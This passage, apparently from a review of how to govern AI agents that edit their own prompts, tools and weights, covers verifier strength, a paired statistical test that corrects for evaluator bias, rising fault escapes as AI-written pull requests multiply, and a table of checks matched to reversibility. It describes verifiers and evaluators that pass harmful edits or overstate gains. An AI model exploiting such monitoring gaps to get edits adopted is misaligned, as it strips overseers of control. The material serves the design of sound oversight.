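If the team hasn't measured one of these, the platform refuses and records why. On Wang and Qi's own platform, the rule allows edits to prompts, tools and skills without a person's approval but requires it for changes to a model's weights.

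Their platform gave a good reason to measure σ. A language model scored sets of training data and was supposed to give lower scores when a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In the deployed configuration, it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. Scores stayed constant in 9 of 37 configurations, with no error message. An easy way to find this problem is to remove the property being scored from the input and see whether the score changes. Replacing the vague instruction with a numerical limit fixed the problem.

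The experiments on undoing changes also support the rule. Restoring a saved prompt brought back the agent's old behaviour, to within the variation between two runs of an unchanged agent. When a language model tried to reverse the change without seeing the old prompt, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points below that level. The verifier rejected all three attempts, so a platform without the old prompt would have had to keep the bad version.

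Rollback didn't undo the effects three approved prompt edits had while they were in use. The edits changed the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Because 20 cases went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success, the average score hardly moved, and a team that watched only the average would have concluded that the edits did almost nothing.

The rule doesn't specify the minimum strength. Weaker verifiers did choose worse edits in the airline experiment, but the difference could have been chance, and Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20 to settle it. A single σ also treats rejecting good work and passing bad work alike, although only the second lets a harmful edit in. Wang and Qi suggest a separate limit on passing bad work where it would do serious harm. Showing that a verifier passes bad work at most 5% of the time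 takes about 59 bad results, each from a different task, with none passed. The judge's four wrong approvals all came from repeated attempts at one task, so they provide much less evidence than wrong approvals on four different tasks would.

### Paired comparison on fresh samples

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, asks for statistical evidence that each edit is an improvement. The team freezes the edited agent, then draws tasks that nobody used to develop it. The edited agent and the version it is compared with both attempt these tasks, which removes variation due to task difficulty.

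An evaluator scores both agents, and it may favour the edited one for its style. A slower and more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, therefore rescores a separate sample to find out how much the evaluator exaggerates the improvement. If d̄ is the average improvement over n tasks and w̄ the average exaggeration over m others, the cautious estimate of the real improvement is

L = d̄ − w̄ − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − √(8 ln(1/e)/m).

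The two square roots allow for chance, and e is the highest risk of error permitted for each. The edit passes only if L is at least δ for one chosen goal and at least −ε for every protected ability, where δ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε is the largest acceptable loss. The test compares the edited agent with its current version on the goal, and with a fixed older version on protected abilities so that small losses can't add up unnoticed over many edits. Permission limits and other mandatory rules apply whatever the scores. An edit that passes then goes through a canary release.

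With one goal, one protected ability, 5,000 tasks in each sample and a total error risk of 5%, the allowances for the first edit are about 0.044 and 0.088. If the agent appears to improve by 0.25 and the evaluator doesn't exaggerate, L is about 0.12, so the edit passes when δ is 0.05. If the evaluator exaggerates by 0.10, L falls to about 0.02 and the edit fails. The error risk allowed for each edit shrinks with the square of its position in the sequence, so the total risk stays below 5% however many edits the agent proposes.

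Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation with 3,000 series of ten edits. About half the edits were harmful, with a true effect of −0.10, but the evaluator exaggerated effects by 0.25, so the harmful edits appeared to improve the agent by 0.15. Without the correction for exaggeration, the rule accepted a harmful edit in 2,997 series. The other three probably contained no harmful edits, as would happen by chance in about three series. With the correction, the rule accepted no harmful edits. But when the sample used for the correction showed an exaggeration of only 0.05, the rule accepted a harmful edit in every series, so the guarantee depends on that sample being representative.

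The simulation used no real agents, and the cost of testing them this way would be a serious obstacle. For the first edit, the method needs 84,564 tasks per measurement to be reasonably sure of accepting an edit that beats its threshold by 0.10. With two agents attempting each task at 10 cents an attempt, one measurement would cost about $17,000. The hundredth edit would need 231,929 tasks per measurement. These are worst-case figures, and other statistical methods may need fewer tasks, but few teams could afford anything close to this for routine edits.

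Wang and Qi's rule seems the more practical starting point, because a team can apply it with a few dozen labelled cases and a saved copy of each version. But it measures whether the verifier can judge individual pieces of work, and a verifier can do that fairly well yet miss an edit that makes the agent slightly worse. Lonkar's paired comparison addresses that problem, and a smaller version would be worth running on edits with a wide effect.

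### More changes mean more escapes

If agents submit more changes, more faults can escape even if the checks catch the same share of them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while its pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size.

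If 5% of pull requests are bad and the checks catch 90% of those, one pull request in 200 lets a fault escape. At that rate, a group of 100 developers would have had about 11 escapes a month before the change and 22 after it. Across the whole company, escapes would have tripled. To keep the company-wide number at its old level, the checks would have to catch about 97% of bad changes. A trial with 60 seeded faults is too small to distinguish a 90% catch rate from a 97% one, since catching 57 is compatible with both.

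The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones stayed roughly flat at the company. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but because the total grew, a flat share still means more faults. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. The share of faults that escaped may therefore have fallen a little, or people may have noticed fewer of them. Reversals are a poor measure of escaped faults because a team can repair a fault with a new change instead, and He and colleagues warn that reversals miss defects and incidents.

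Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, found that human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI wrote the code. Fewer comments could mean less attention or cleaner code. Either way, a catch rate measured a year ago may no longer apply, so the team should repeat the seeded trial whenever its reviewers, models or checks change.

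### Matching the checks to the change

People can't examine every change at this volume, so the team has to decide which ones need the most scrutiny. Lonkar recommends assigning each change a risk level before testing it, so that nobody can relax the requirements after seeing the results. The level could reasonably depend on whether the team can undo the change and how many people or systems it could affect in the meantime.

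| Can the team undo it? | How far does it reach? | Example | What it should need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, by restoring a saved version | One internal tool | New wording in an agent's prompt | Automated checks with a measured catch rate, and a canary with automatic rollback |
| Yes, by restoring a saved version | All users, or a resource that services share | The pool change | The same, plus a limit on the total load, an overload test, a reviewer and a release in waves |
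| Only the settings, because messages or payments remain | A few users | A new refund process for one region | Automated checks, a preview of each action, a reviewer, and an outbox that holds actions during the canary |
| Only the settings, because wrong records remain | All users | A new way to calculate order totals | A shadow run on a separate database branch, a reviewer, long bake times, and a record of which version wrote each order |
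| No | Any | Deleting a database column, or retraining a model without keeping the old one | A person's approval whatever the checks report, a backup that the change can't delete, and a successful test of restoring it |
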